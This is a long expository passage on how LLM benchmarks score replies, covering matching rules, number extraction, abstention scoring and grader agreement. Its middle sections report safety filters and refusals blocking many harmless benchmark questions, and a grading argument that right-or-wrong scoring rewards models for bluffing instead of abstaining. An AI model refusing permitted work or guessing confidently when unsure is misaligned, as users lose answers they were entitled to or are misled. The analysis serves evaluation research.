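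Exact match rejected 78% of the correct replies and accepted only one of the 239 incorrect ones. To find out why, the team examined the 448 correct replies with an F1 of 0.3 or less. Of these, 61% were just more elaborate than the reference, such as "yes, he is member of the band" for "yes". Another 11% answered open-ended questions such as "what was the watergate scandal?", which have many good answers that share few words.

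A more tolerant string rule fixes only some of the other errors. Recall-based matching accepts "August 25, 1939" when the reference is "1939", because the more specific reply contains the reference. It rejects "1939" when the reference is the full date, though both answers may be acceptable. It also can't match "Four seasons" with "4 seasons", or "from India" with "Indian nationality", because neither string contains the other. For these pairs, the tester has to add more reference strings, convert number words to digits, or use a grader that compares meanings.

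Some reference lists also have the wrong structure for exact match. When a question in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, asks for all the states in a region, each reference string may contain only one state. The reply "Vermont and Maine" then doesn't equal any reference string. The any-string rule would accept it, but it would also accept "Vermont" alone.

### Recall as a measure for wordy models

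Based on these findings, Adlakha and colleagues recommended token recall for instruction-tuned models. As they acknowledge, other researchers had recently ignored extra words too, counting a reply as correct if it contained the whole reference string. Their contribution was to check such rules against human judgments of wordy replies. Token recall agreed with those judgments better than the other word-overlap measures they tried.

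The average scores show what each rule would do to a reported result:

| Measure | Average for correct replies | Average for incorrect replies | Implied score for all 1,200 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 18% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 38% |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 73% |

The last column weights the two averages by the numbers of correct and incorrect replies. Recall comes closest to the human figure because the credit it gives incorrect replies offsets some of the credit it fails to give correct ones. Without the credit for incorrect replies, the recall score would have been about 68%. On a harder test, with more incorrect replies, the same average of 0.23 for those replies could push the score above the true accuracy.

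The scoring rule also changed which model came first. Adlakha and colleagues compared the four models on Natural Questions with FiD, a much smaller model fine-tuned on that test. FiD had the highest exact match score at 46.6%, while GPT-3.5 scored 1.4% and Llama-2 0.6%. By recall, Llama-2 led with 59.3%, followed by GPT-3.5 with 58.0% and FiD with 54.5%.

The 46-point exact match gap between FiD and Llama-2 clearly reflects the form of the replies, since FiD had learned to imitate the short reference answers and Llama-2 was not prompted to do so. Llama-2's five-point lead by recall is less certain. Longer replies have more chances to include a word from the reference, and the human check didn't cover FiD, so nobody knows whether FiD's wrong answers receive as much credit under recall as Llama-2's do. It is safest to conclude that the large models were about as good as the specialised one.

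### Number formats in multilingual mathematics

Numbers might seem to avoid these problems, because they have no synonyms. But the same number can take several written forms, and extraction code often recognises only one of them. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced a large apparent weakness in non-English mathematics partly to this fault. (The paper is unrelated to *Mind the Gap*, the study of spaces after the colon.)

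They tested 11 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. They prompted the models to give their reasoning, then end with a line containing "Answer:", or its translation, and a whole number. At first, they extracted answers with code from a widely used page on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. The code finds the answer word, deletes all commas after it, takes the last number, and removes zeros at the end of a decimal.

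This works for English number formats but not for others, and each of the following correct replies scores zero. If the model writes two thousand as "2.000", with a dot separating thousands, the code reads it as a decimal, strips the zeros and records 2. If the model writes "2 000", the code splits it into two numbers and records "000". If it writes eighteen as "18,00", the code deletes the comma and records 1800.

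The new extraction takes the last number anywhere in the reply, drops two final zeros after a comma or dot, and deletes the remaining separators. Peter and colleagues also converted Bengali numerals to the digits used in the reference answers and corrected badly translated and ambiguous questions. The table gives the effect of the new extraction alone and the combined effect of all the changes, in percent correct.

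| Model and language | Original extraction | New extraction | New extraction and corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 82.4 | 91.2 | 98.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, French | 83.6 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, French | 91.2 | 91.2 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Bengali | 74.0 | 80.8 | 85.6 |

GPT-5 originally scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. New extraction code raised the French score by ten points, and after both corrections the gap was 1.2 points, or three questions. A researcher who trusted the original figures would have concluded that GPT-5 was much worse at mathematics in French.

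The fault also distorted comparisons between models, because they wrote numbers differently. In French, DeepSeek V3 first appeared to lead GPT-5 by 11.2 points, but the new extraction alone cut the gap to 1.2. In Bengali, the larger Gemma model wrote correct answers in Bengali numerals, so it trailed the smaller one by 28.8 points under the original code. With the new code, it led by 5.6.

Separators may not account for the whole change in French. The new code also stopped requiring the answer word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 0.8 points from this in English, where separators shouldn't matter. German also writes thousands with a dot, but the new extraction didn't change any model's German score, probably because the models wrote German answers without separators. Peter and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

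The new code also has faults, and Peter and colleagues warn against using it elsewhere without revision. It relies on every answer being a whole number. A reply of "12.5" becomes 125, so it would get credit if the reference were 125. A reply that ends "18 dollars for 3 people" becomes 3. A more general solution would take the language's number format into account and compare numerical values instead of strings. But "2.000" would still be ambiguous when a model answers a French question in the English style.

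### Should the format count towards the score?

Some researchers defend strict matching even though it rejects correct answers. In *GRAB*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2024) tested 20 models on 2,170 questions about graphs, such as estimating the average of several data series. They told the models to give only the answer, without reasoning steps. Their scoring program removed spaces at the start of the reply and then required every character to match the correct answer. A reply beginning "The answer is" scored zero even if the number was right.

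Supporters of strict matching argue that obeying the instruction is part of the task. A model that reads graphs perfectly but doesn't reliably follow output instructions is of little use to someone whose software has to process the reply. Strict matching also needs no human graders or second model to score the answers.

The argument for exact match is strongest when the prompt states the required form and the intended use requires that form just as strictly. A zero for an extra sentence can show that a model failed to follow instructions only if the prompt asked for a short answer. The argument doesn't support exact match on the replies that Adlakha and colleagues collected, since their prompt didn't ask for brevity.

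Even with a clear instruction, the score combines two abilities, answering correctly and following the required format. When a rule accepts no wrong replies, the score is c(1 − r), where c is the share of replies that are correct and r is the share of correct replies that the rule rejects. A score of 10% could therefore come from a model that is right 10% of the time and always follows the format, or from one that is right half the time and follows the format in a fifth of those cases. Better extraction or an enforced format may fix the second model's score within a day, whereas the first model needs to get better at reading graphs.

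Reka Core, the largest of three related models in the test, shows the problem. It scored 1.5% overall, while the two smaller models scored 9.3% and 9.4%. On simple counting questions, it scored 0% and the smaller models each scored 18.3%. Roberts and colleagues report that Reka Core was poor at following the format instruction, so its score is very weak evidence of how well it reads graphs.

They also checked how much strict matching affected the scores by having a language model extract the answer from each reply before the exact comparison. For most models, the scores barely changed, whether the extractor was Gemini 1.5 Pro or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Roberts and colleagues take this as support for strict matching, because most models could follow the instruction well enough. The result does show that strict matching did little harm to most of the models tested, but it also means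 that strictness added little information about them. For the few models it did affect, strictness made the score harder to interpret.

Testers can keep the benefits of strictness by reporting both the share of replies in the requested form and the accuracy after tolerant extraction. Some software already records format failures. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, a reply that lacks the expected pattern scores zero and is labelled "invalid_response_format", while an empty reply is labelled "no_response". The labels don't change the average score, but testers can use them to count how many zeros are due to the form of the reply.

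## When a refusal or "I don't know" is marked wrong

Better matching can find a correct answer written in an unexpected form, but some replies contain no answer. On RULER's magic number question, five different events all result in a score of zero.

| Event | What the harness receives | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with hidden numbers." | The model declined, whether or not it had found the number |
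| Abstention | "I'm not sure which number is meant." | The model had a candidate but didn't commit to it |
| Claim of absence | "The text doesn't mention a magic number." | The model searched and missed the number |
| Empty or broken reply | Nothing, or text that stops before the answer | The reply hit a token limit, or a setting was wrong |
| Filter block | Nothing, plus a refusal code | A separate program stopped the request |

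Unlike an abstention, a claim that a number is absent can be true or false. It is correct if the tester never planted one.

A filter block comes from a classifier, a program that checks requests and replies for dangerous topics. Anthropic's interface returns the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A harness can easily lose this information. One sample function in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* joins the text of a long reply across several calls and returns an empty string if the filter blocks the first call. Empty text alone doesn't prove a filter block, since Claude sometimes ends its turn normally without writing anything.

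A filter can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but a harness that keeps it might find the reference answer there and give credit.

A test's format can trigger a refusal. One of Anthropic's refusal categories covers requests for the model's internal reasoning, and Anthropic lists a reasoning field in JSON output as a common cause. Fan's experiments used such a field to protect accuracy, so a harness that copies this design could cause refusals on harmless mathematics problems.

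Inspect can mark a refusal or an empty reply as "no answer" instead of "incorrect", but the default averaging step turns this mark into a zero before Inspect computes the metrics, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*. Inspect leaves scoring errors and a model grader's unreadable verdicts out of the average. With one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict, it reports 50%, not 25%. A tester whose scoring code raises an error on an empty reply would therefore get a higher score than one whose code marks it wrong.

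### Safety filters in benchmark runs

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked many harmless test questions. Testers could count each block as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI sent blocked questions to the older model for its main results because of the "high rate of refusals" (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI also published scores that count refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with help from an older model, Opus 4.8, and 55.56% without it, dropping from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied correct answers to nearly 38% of the questions. Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows about science, since one includes another model's answers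 and the other counts blocked questions as wrong. The average over Vals AI's main tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the blocks were concentrated in a few subjects.

Leaving out the blocked questions gives a third score, but it has its own bias. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. The published percentages imply these counts:

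| What the score includes | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, with help from other models | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| All tasks, with assisted tasks as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Only tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The last figure is too high if the filter tended to block harder tasks. That is possible, because only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks passed, but weaker fallback models would also explain the low pass rate.

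Scoring every model on the same unblocked tasks gives a fairer comparison. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reports this comparison for Fable 5. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

The drop in score a filter causes is easiest to measure when two models differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's results show a 5.1-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

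The harness affects how often a model refuses. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on SpatialBench-Verified with two harnesses, and the model refused 49.3% of the time in one and 16.8% in the other. With Claude Opus 5, the pattern was generally reversed. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically about 1,900 tokens into its output, so a tester who checks only the start of each reply would miss them.

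Testers also need to know which model answered. Fortune (2026) reported that, after criticism of silent downgrades, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8". Anthropic's Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer.

### Should a refusal count as a failure?

In a test of whether a model can find a fact, a refusal is closer to missing data than to a wrong answer. Claude 2.1 could find the sandwich sentence in nearly every case where it had seemed to fail. This reasoning applies even more strongly to tests of dangerous abilities. A model that refuses to attempt a cyberattack would score zero, and a reader might conclude that it couldn't carry one out even if someone bypassed its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests and treated refusals as a quality problem, along with faulty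 tool use.

If a score is meant to measure what a customer will receive, refusals are part of the result. A developer whose harmless question is refused gains nothing from the model's ability to answer it. Anthropic concedes in its report on Fable 5.1 that its classifiers "will continue to block some benign or borderline uses". For a customer whose software retries blocked requests on another model, the combined score is the relevant one, but it measures the two models together. The score also needs a date, because the company can change its filters at any time.

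Some tests measure whether the model refuses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes 450 prompts, some that sound dangerous but are harmless and others that are unsafe. An answer prefix that stopped the model from refusing would prevent the test from measuring this.

RULER tests ability, so trying to prevent refusals is reasonable. But its prefix also suppresses abstentions, which are more informative than refusals. A model that abstains because it can't tell four numbers apart has partly failed the task, while one that refuses on policy grounds may have solved it.

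### How a forced answer turns doubt into a guess

Suppose a text contains the right number and three decoys. Model A answers 60% of the questions correctly, gets 10% wrong and abstains on 30%. Model B never abstains and gets 65% right, so it scores five points higher.

The tester now adds a prefix that compels an answer. If u is the share of abstentions and g is the chance that a forced guess is right, then

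forced accuracy = accuracy before + u × g

If Model A picks one of the four numbers at random, g is 0.25 and its accuracy rises to 60% + 30% × 0.25 = 67.5%. It now leads Model B, although it has learned nothing. Its wrong answers also rise from 10% to 32.5% of the total, which matters to anyone who would prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

Forcing an answer can still be useful because it gives credit for partial knowledge that abstentions hide. Model A may have ruled out two decoys before abstaining, in which case g is 0.5 and its forced score reaches 75%. Forcing also compares models on the same basis, however often they would otherwise abstain. Reporting both scores shows how much of the difference between two models comes from how readily each one abstains.

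### ONERULER and the option to answer "none"

A test can instead let the model say that the answer isn't there. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) built such a test, ONERULER, by adapting RULER to 26 languages. They wrote the instructions in English, and native speakers translated them into the other 25.

ONERULER has seven tasks. In five, the model must find magic numbers in a book (*Little Women* for English), and in the other two it must find the ten most common words in a list. Each task has 50 examples per language at each of four lengths, from 8K to 128K tokens, or 5,200 prompts per task for each model. Unlike RULER, ONERULER has no answer prefix. Its prompts include an instruction to put the answer between tags.

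Every magic number question ends with "If no such numbers exist, please answer 'none'." In one task, "none" is the correct answer because the text contains only four decoys. In the other four tasks, the text always contains the number or numbers asked for.

Kim and colleagues also ran the basic task without the added sentence to measure its effect. Average accuracy at 128K tokens was 32% lower with the sentence. Many of the errors were answers that the number was missing, although the text contained it. OpenAI's o3-mini-high was especially prone to this error.

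Random guessing can't explain why scores were higher without the sentence, because the chance of guessing a seven-digit number is negligible. The models could therefore find many of the numbers that they said were missing when the sentence was included. Kim and colleagues suspect that the option to say a number was missing made models too cautious, or that the models had trained on similar questions without it. This doesn't make the easier version a better test, because a person searching a contract often doesn't know whether a clause exists, and a model that is reliable only when told that it does is less useful to them.

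The task with no right number tests for the opposite error, which models often made by returning a decoy. A model that always replied "none" would get full marks on that task and zero on the other four, so the scores need to be considered together.

Accuracy also varied by language, in a surprising order. At the two longest lengths, average accuracy on the magic number tasks was 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. At 128K, o3-mini-high scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English. On English text at 64K tokens, switching the instructions from English to Korean lowered accuracy from 91% to 71%. The ranking of languages is weak evidence about how well models read each one, because the books differ between languages and a model may answer "none" more often in one language than in another.

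ONERULER excludes refusals from its accuracy figures, along with replies from reasoning models that ran out of tokens. This matters most for the word-list tasks, where o3-mini-high almost never finished within its 10,000-token limit. Its accuracy on those tasks is based only on the few replies it completed.

### Does right-or-wrong grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading teaches models to bluff. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a guess that is very unlikely to be right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will rank above one that has the same knowledge but abstains when unsure.

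"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth may give some credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. The paper concludes that special tests for invented facts won't change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

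The arithmetic correctly describes what a score-maximising model would do, but it doesn't prove that benchmark scores made today's models behave this way. Experiments on training rewards support part of the link. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B the same reward for admitting uncertainty as for a correct answer. The model had rarely abstained before, but after this training it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Both papers changed the training reward directly, so the influence of public leaderboards on developers is still a plausible inference.

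In ONERULER, models answered "none" too readily, but those false answers may themselves be guesses, because "none" can earn a point in that test. The result is therefore not a clear counterexample.

Another objection is that guesses can be useful. Someone who can check a page number in seconds would rather have a doubtful one than none. Scoring an abstention as zero suits that use, but it is much less suitable for medical questions.

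Kalai and colleagues propose to state the required confidence in each question. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. For 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2. A threshold of zero restores ordinary grading and suits the page-number case.

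This scheme tests both whether a model knows the answer and whether it can judge its own confidence. Some models may not follow the instruction. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories, which leave out hedged answers and treat small and large errors alike.

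### Tests with three outcomes

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. This equals 2c/(1 + a), where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted. The F-score still rewards some guessing, because an extra guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is above half the current score.

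The Qwen3-8B experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table uses its PopQA results and assumes that the untrained model attempted about 95% of the questions. This assumption is consistent with the small fall in accuracy that *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 21% | 18% |
| Incorrect, share of all questions | 74% | 27% |
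| Not attempted | 5% | 55% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| F-score | 22% | 25% |
| Correct minus incorrect | −53 | −9 |

The trained model scores slightly worse on ordinary accuracy but better on every measure that accounts for abstentions. A penalty of less than a tenth of a point per wrong answer would be enough to put it ahead on accuracy too.

A model can inflate its accuracy on attempted questions by answering only the ones it finds easiest. Tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions have a similar weakness. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes 100 questions on which abstaining is always correct, so a model that never answered would score 100% on them. On its separate set of 50 mixed questions, two GPT-4o models told to abstain when unsure never answered when they shouldn't have, but declined 10% of the answerable questions.

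AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model could score 40 with 70% right and 30% wrong, or with 50% right, 10% wrong and 40% unanswered. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June 2026, seven points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes the lead to more correct answers, not to fewer invented ones. Opus 4.8 handled 9% of the questions after Fable 5's filters blocked them, so the score combines results from two models.

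## How well string rules agree with human and model graders

Testers can estimate how often a scoring rule is wrong by having people grade a random sample of the replies it scored. The share of correct replies the rule rejected estimates r, and the share of incorrect replies it credited estimates w. The sample must include replies the rule accepted as well as ones it rejected, because wrongly credited replies occur only among the accepted ones.

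Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If r is 10%, an estimate from 100 correct replies has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. If a check of n replies finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

Some studies report only how often a string rule agrees with the graders' labels. This figure depends on how many replies are correct, so it can mislead. If models answer 15% of the questions on a hard test correctly, a rule that marks every reply wrong will agree with the labels 85% of the time.

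### Text patterns against 1,200 human labels

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open European language model, compares grading by a text pattern and by model graders with human grading. The developers took 100 questions from each of four tests and had a person check three models' replies against the reference answers, which gave 1,200 labels. They also graded the replies with a text pattern and with three large model graders, whose verdicts they averaged. The models were prompted to answer with "the answer is X". The table gives the percent correct on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

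| Test and model | Text pattern | Model graders | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | 84.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| MMLU, Qwen-3-32B | 79.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU, Gemma-3-27B | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3-32B | 59.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-3-27B | 82.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |

On MMLU, Gemma leads Qwen by one point under the text pattern, but Qwen leads by five points according to the human grader and by four according to the model graders. On GSM8K, Gemma's 25-point lead over Llama shrinks to one point. The developers attribute the MMLU result largely to Gemma following the requested format more strictly. The pattern could not handle every variation, such as an answer in bold, in italics or inside a box.

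The report doesn't list the pattern's errors, but its published correlations are enough to recover them. For Llama on GSM8K, the person accepted 92 replies and the pattern accepted 57. If the pattern credited no incorrect reply, then both accepted 57, both rejected 8, and the pattern wrongly rejected the other 35. The correlation between the two sets of grades would then be

(57 × 8 − 35 × 0) / √(57 × 43 × 92 × 8) = 0.34

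which matches the published figure. The same assumption reproduces the correlation for all 12 combinations of model and test. In total, the pattern wrongly rejected 128 of 885 correct replies (14.5%) and credited none of the 315 incorrect ones, so its true w is probably below 1%.

The share of correct replies it rejected varied widely, from zero for Gemma on three of the tests to 38% for Llama on GSM8K. This limits how far a tester can correct scores afterwards. If s is the measured score, the formula for measured accuracy can be solved for the true accuracy:

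c = (s − w) / (1 − r − w)

The formula restores Llama's GSM8K score from 57% to 92% when it uses Llama's own error rate, but raises it to only 64.6% when it uses Gemma's rate of 11.8%. A tester therefore needs labelled replies from every model.

The model graders' scores were never more than two points from the human grader's. The two largest gaps were both overestimates. One was for Gemma on MMLU-Pro, where the text pattern had agreed with the human grader on every reply. One of the three model graders was a Qwen model, but the scores show no clear sign that the panel favoured Qwen. The ranking on MMLU is less certain than the grading errors, because a five-point gap on 100 questions could be due to chance.

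### Unreadable format and failed comparison

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering 36 open-weight models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on 15 tests: six multiple-choice, four reading and five mathematics. The prompt asked each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and a text pattern extracted whatever came after those words.

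Multiple-choice answers then had to match exactly, while a program called Math-Verify compared mathematical expressions. For the reading tests, the team used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. In its usual form, ROUGE-L penalizes extra words, as F1 does.

There were too many replies for people to label, so a large NVIDIA model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled them all. Eleven people then labelled a random sample, and 97.5% of their 3,212 labels matched Nemotron's. In a third of the 80 disagreements, the reply was open to interpretation. Long replies accounted for 22% and fine differences in meaning for 9%. The rest were reading errors, 19% by people and 17% by Nemotron.

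The paper's abstract says that string rules correlate poorly with human judgments, but its main results measure agreement with Nemotron. If the human sample is representative, a rule's agreement with people differs from its agreement with Nemotron by at most 2.5 points.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues split each model's lost accuracy into two parts. The first comes from correct replies in which the pattern found no answer. For example, Llama-3 1B correctly explained what the abbreviation "ISA" stood for in a passage but never wrote "Final answer:". The second comes from comparisons that failed after the pattern had found an answer. Falcon-3 7B correctly ended a geometry problem with "Final answer:" and 45, but LaTeX code for a box around the number prevented a match.

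The table shows how many points the text pattern and string rules changed each score by, compared with Nemotron's labels. The last column is the average change in the model's rank among the 36 models.

| Model and kind of test | Total change | From unreadable format | From comparison | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | Down 13.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, reading | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | Down 2.1 |
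| Llama-3 70B, reading | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | Up 6.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |

Llama-3 70B on mathematics and Gemma-3 27B on reading lost almost the same amount, but for different reasons. A broader text pattern could recover most of Llama's loss. The existing pattern already found Gemma's answers, so recovering Gemma's loss would require a different comparison rule instead.

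Llama's average also hides large differences between the mathematics tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the pattern failed to extract an answer from 92% of Llama's replies, and Llama's score fell by 73.1 points. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, the pattern failed on every reply, but the score fell by only 10 points because most of the answers were wrong anyway.

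The reading prompt asked for the exact words from the passage, but Gemma's answers were often too wordy to score well on overlap. RULER's recall-based matching would probably have accepted many of them. Gemma's 28.7-point loss is therefore evidence against ROUGE-L as a measure of correctness, not against RULER's rule, even though the four reading tests include HotpotQA and a version of SQuAD, from which RULER takes its reading questions.

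A large loss doesn't always move a model far in the ranking. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points on the reading tests but fell only about two places, since most other models lost heavily too. Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points and rose in the ranking. On multiple choice, Gemma-3 4B rose six places with almost no change in its score, because models that had been ahead of it lost points under the rule. Qwen-3 32B fell furthest, and nearly all of its loss came from comparison, perhaps because the model added the option's text after the letter.

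Counting the replies in which the pattern finds no answer is a useful check on a chat template, but it would miss this kind of failure. The pattern found an answer in every reply SmolLM-2 1.7B gave on the easy ARC science questions, yet the model's score was 79.2 points too low.

A score can also be nearly right when the rule misgrades many replies, because wrongly credited and wrongly rejected replies offset each other. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, Llama-3 1B scored only 2.0 points too high, but the rule disagreed with Nemotron on 9.6% of its replies. These figures imply that the rule wrongly credited 5.8% of the replies and wrongly rejected 3.8%, since the two shares must add up to 9.6% and differ by 2.0 points.

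### Replacing the text pattern with a small trained grader

The team's proposed replacement, which the paper is named after, is a grader with 210 million parameters. It takes the question, the reply and the reference answer, and outputs the probability that the reply is correct, instead of writing text as a chat model does. Training it on about a million replies labelled by Nemotron took about 20 hours of GPU time.

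The table gives each method's agreement with Nemotron in percent. In the combined method, the small grader judges only replies that the text pattern can't parse. The last column gives the mean of the published task figures for a general chat model used as a grader.

| Kind of test | Text pattern and string rule | Combined method | Small grader alone | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 | 97.4 |
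| Reading | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 |

The small grader roughly matches a model more than 50 times its size. Its advantage over the string rules would survive even if Nemotron's mistakes all counted against it, since they could shrink the gap by at most about 5 points and the smallest gap is 6.6. (The paper's main table gives the string rule only 68.0% on GPQA, which is probably a misprint, because the model-by-model figures average 86.5%.)

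The combined method helps little because most errors occur after the pattern has found an answer. A tester could instead trust the replies that the string rule accepts and send the rest to a grader. In the *EuroLLM-22B* sample, the grader would have received 443 of the 1,200 replies, including all 128 that the rule wrongly rejected. This works only when the rule accepts almost no incorrect replies, so it doesn't suit recall-based matching.

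The small grader also has weaknesses. On the 2025 AIME, it agreed with Nemotron on only 17 of Ministral-3 3B's 30 replies, while the string rule agreed on 24. Most of these replies lacked the "Final answer:" line. When the team trained a version of the grader without the question, agreement fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on reading tests but didn't change on mathematics. A tester could therefore probably leave out the question and RULER's long text when checking a magic number.

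A grader that handles free text also lets the tester drop the format instruction, and dropping it can change the models' answers. Without the instruction, the models' average accuracy on the four reading tests was 4 to 11 points higher by Nemotron's labels. Part of this gain may be real, because the models no longer had to copy an exact phrase, and part may come from Nemotron marking longer replies correct too easily.

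### Hand checks of substring matching

There is less direct evidence on rules that search for the reference answer inside the reply. Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025), in *Problem Solved?*, used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to extract names, dates and job titles from registration forms. They compared exact match, a substring rule of this kind and a fuzzy rule that accepts strings at least 80% similar. The average F1 score over all extracted values was 0.650 with exact match, 0.676 with the substring rule and 0.733 with the fuzzy rule.

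They then checked by hand the cases that exact match had rejected but a softer rule had accepted. All 37 substring matches passed, as did 98.4% of the 91 fuzzy matches. With only 37 cases, the substring rule's true error rate among such matches could still be as high as 8%.

The labels were also lenient, so a stricter reader would have found more errors. Colakoglu and colleagues counted a match as an error only if the model had chosen a wrong value when the right one was available. They accepted extra information, such as "Daniel Manatt Todd" for "Daniel Manatt", and values the model had invented, such as a date three days off.

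The sample included only cases that the substring rule had accepted, so the check can't measure how many correct answers the rule rejects, and the paper's recall figure of 100% follows automatically. The forms also require specific values, so the result provides little evidence about long replies that list several candidates or deny the right answer.

### Strengths and faults of model graders

Model graders handle differences in wording that string rules miss, and the best ones agree closely with people. *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to grade answers to questions about web pages. People agreed with its grades in over 99% of 150 random cases, or all but at most one.

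This check is stronger evidence about correct replies than about incorrect ones. On web pages with advertisements and menus removed, the best models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so a sample from such pages might contain fewer than ten wrong answers. The grader was also one of the main models being tested. Its agreement with people fell to 95% on a harder task, which was to decide whether the two extracted facts in each of 150 pairs had the same meaning.

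Even a model trained to grade can do it poorly. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, JudgeLM 33B, one such model, agreed with Nemotron on only 65.4% of replies to the harder ARC questions. Qwen-3 0.6B agreed on 50.2%, which rose to 98.1% after training on the same data as the small grader. BLEURT, an older model that rates how similar two texts are, had an agreement rate of 85.3% on the 2025 AIME and 26.4% on GSM8K. Those figures almost equal the shares of incorrect replies on the two tests, so BLEURT was rejecting nearly every reply.

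Cost is another drawback of model graders. The *EuroLLM-22B* developers used a panel of three graders for their tests. Grading RULER's 39,000 replies per model that way would require 117,000 verdicts for each model tested. The small trained grader takes about 0.2 seconds per reply on a laptop processor, or a little over two hours for the whole set, if it doesn't have to read RULER's long texts. With larger graders, testers can save money by asking for the verdict alone, since Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that letting graders reason first didn't make them more accurate. They also found that accuracy levelled off at around 10 billion parameters.

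A model grader's verdict also depends on its instructions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told their graders to accept a reply only if its final answer meant the same as the reference answer. That should rule out the earlier reply that listed the four correct magic numbers along with six wrong ones. Sun and colleagues asked their grader only whether the answer was correct according to the reference, so the grader had to decide whether the extra numbers mattered. A grader told to ignore additional details would accept a correct reply with a harmless introduction, but it could also accept the reply with six wrong numbers, as recall-based matching does.

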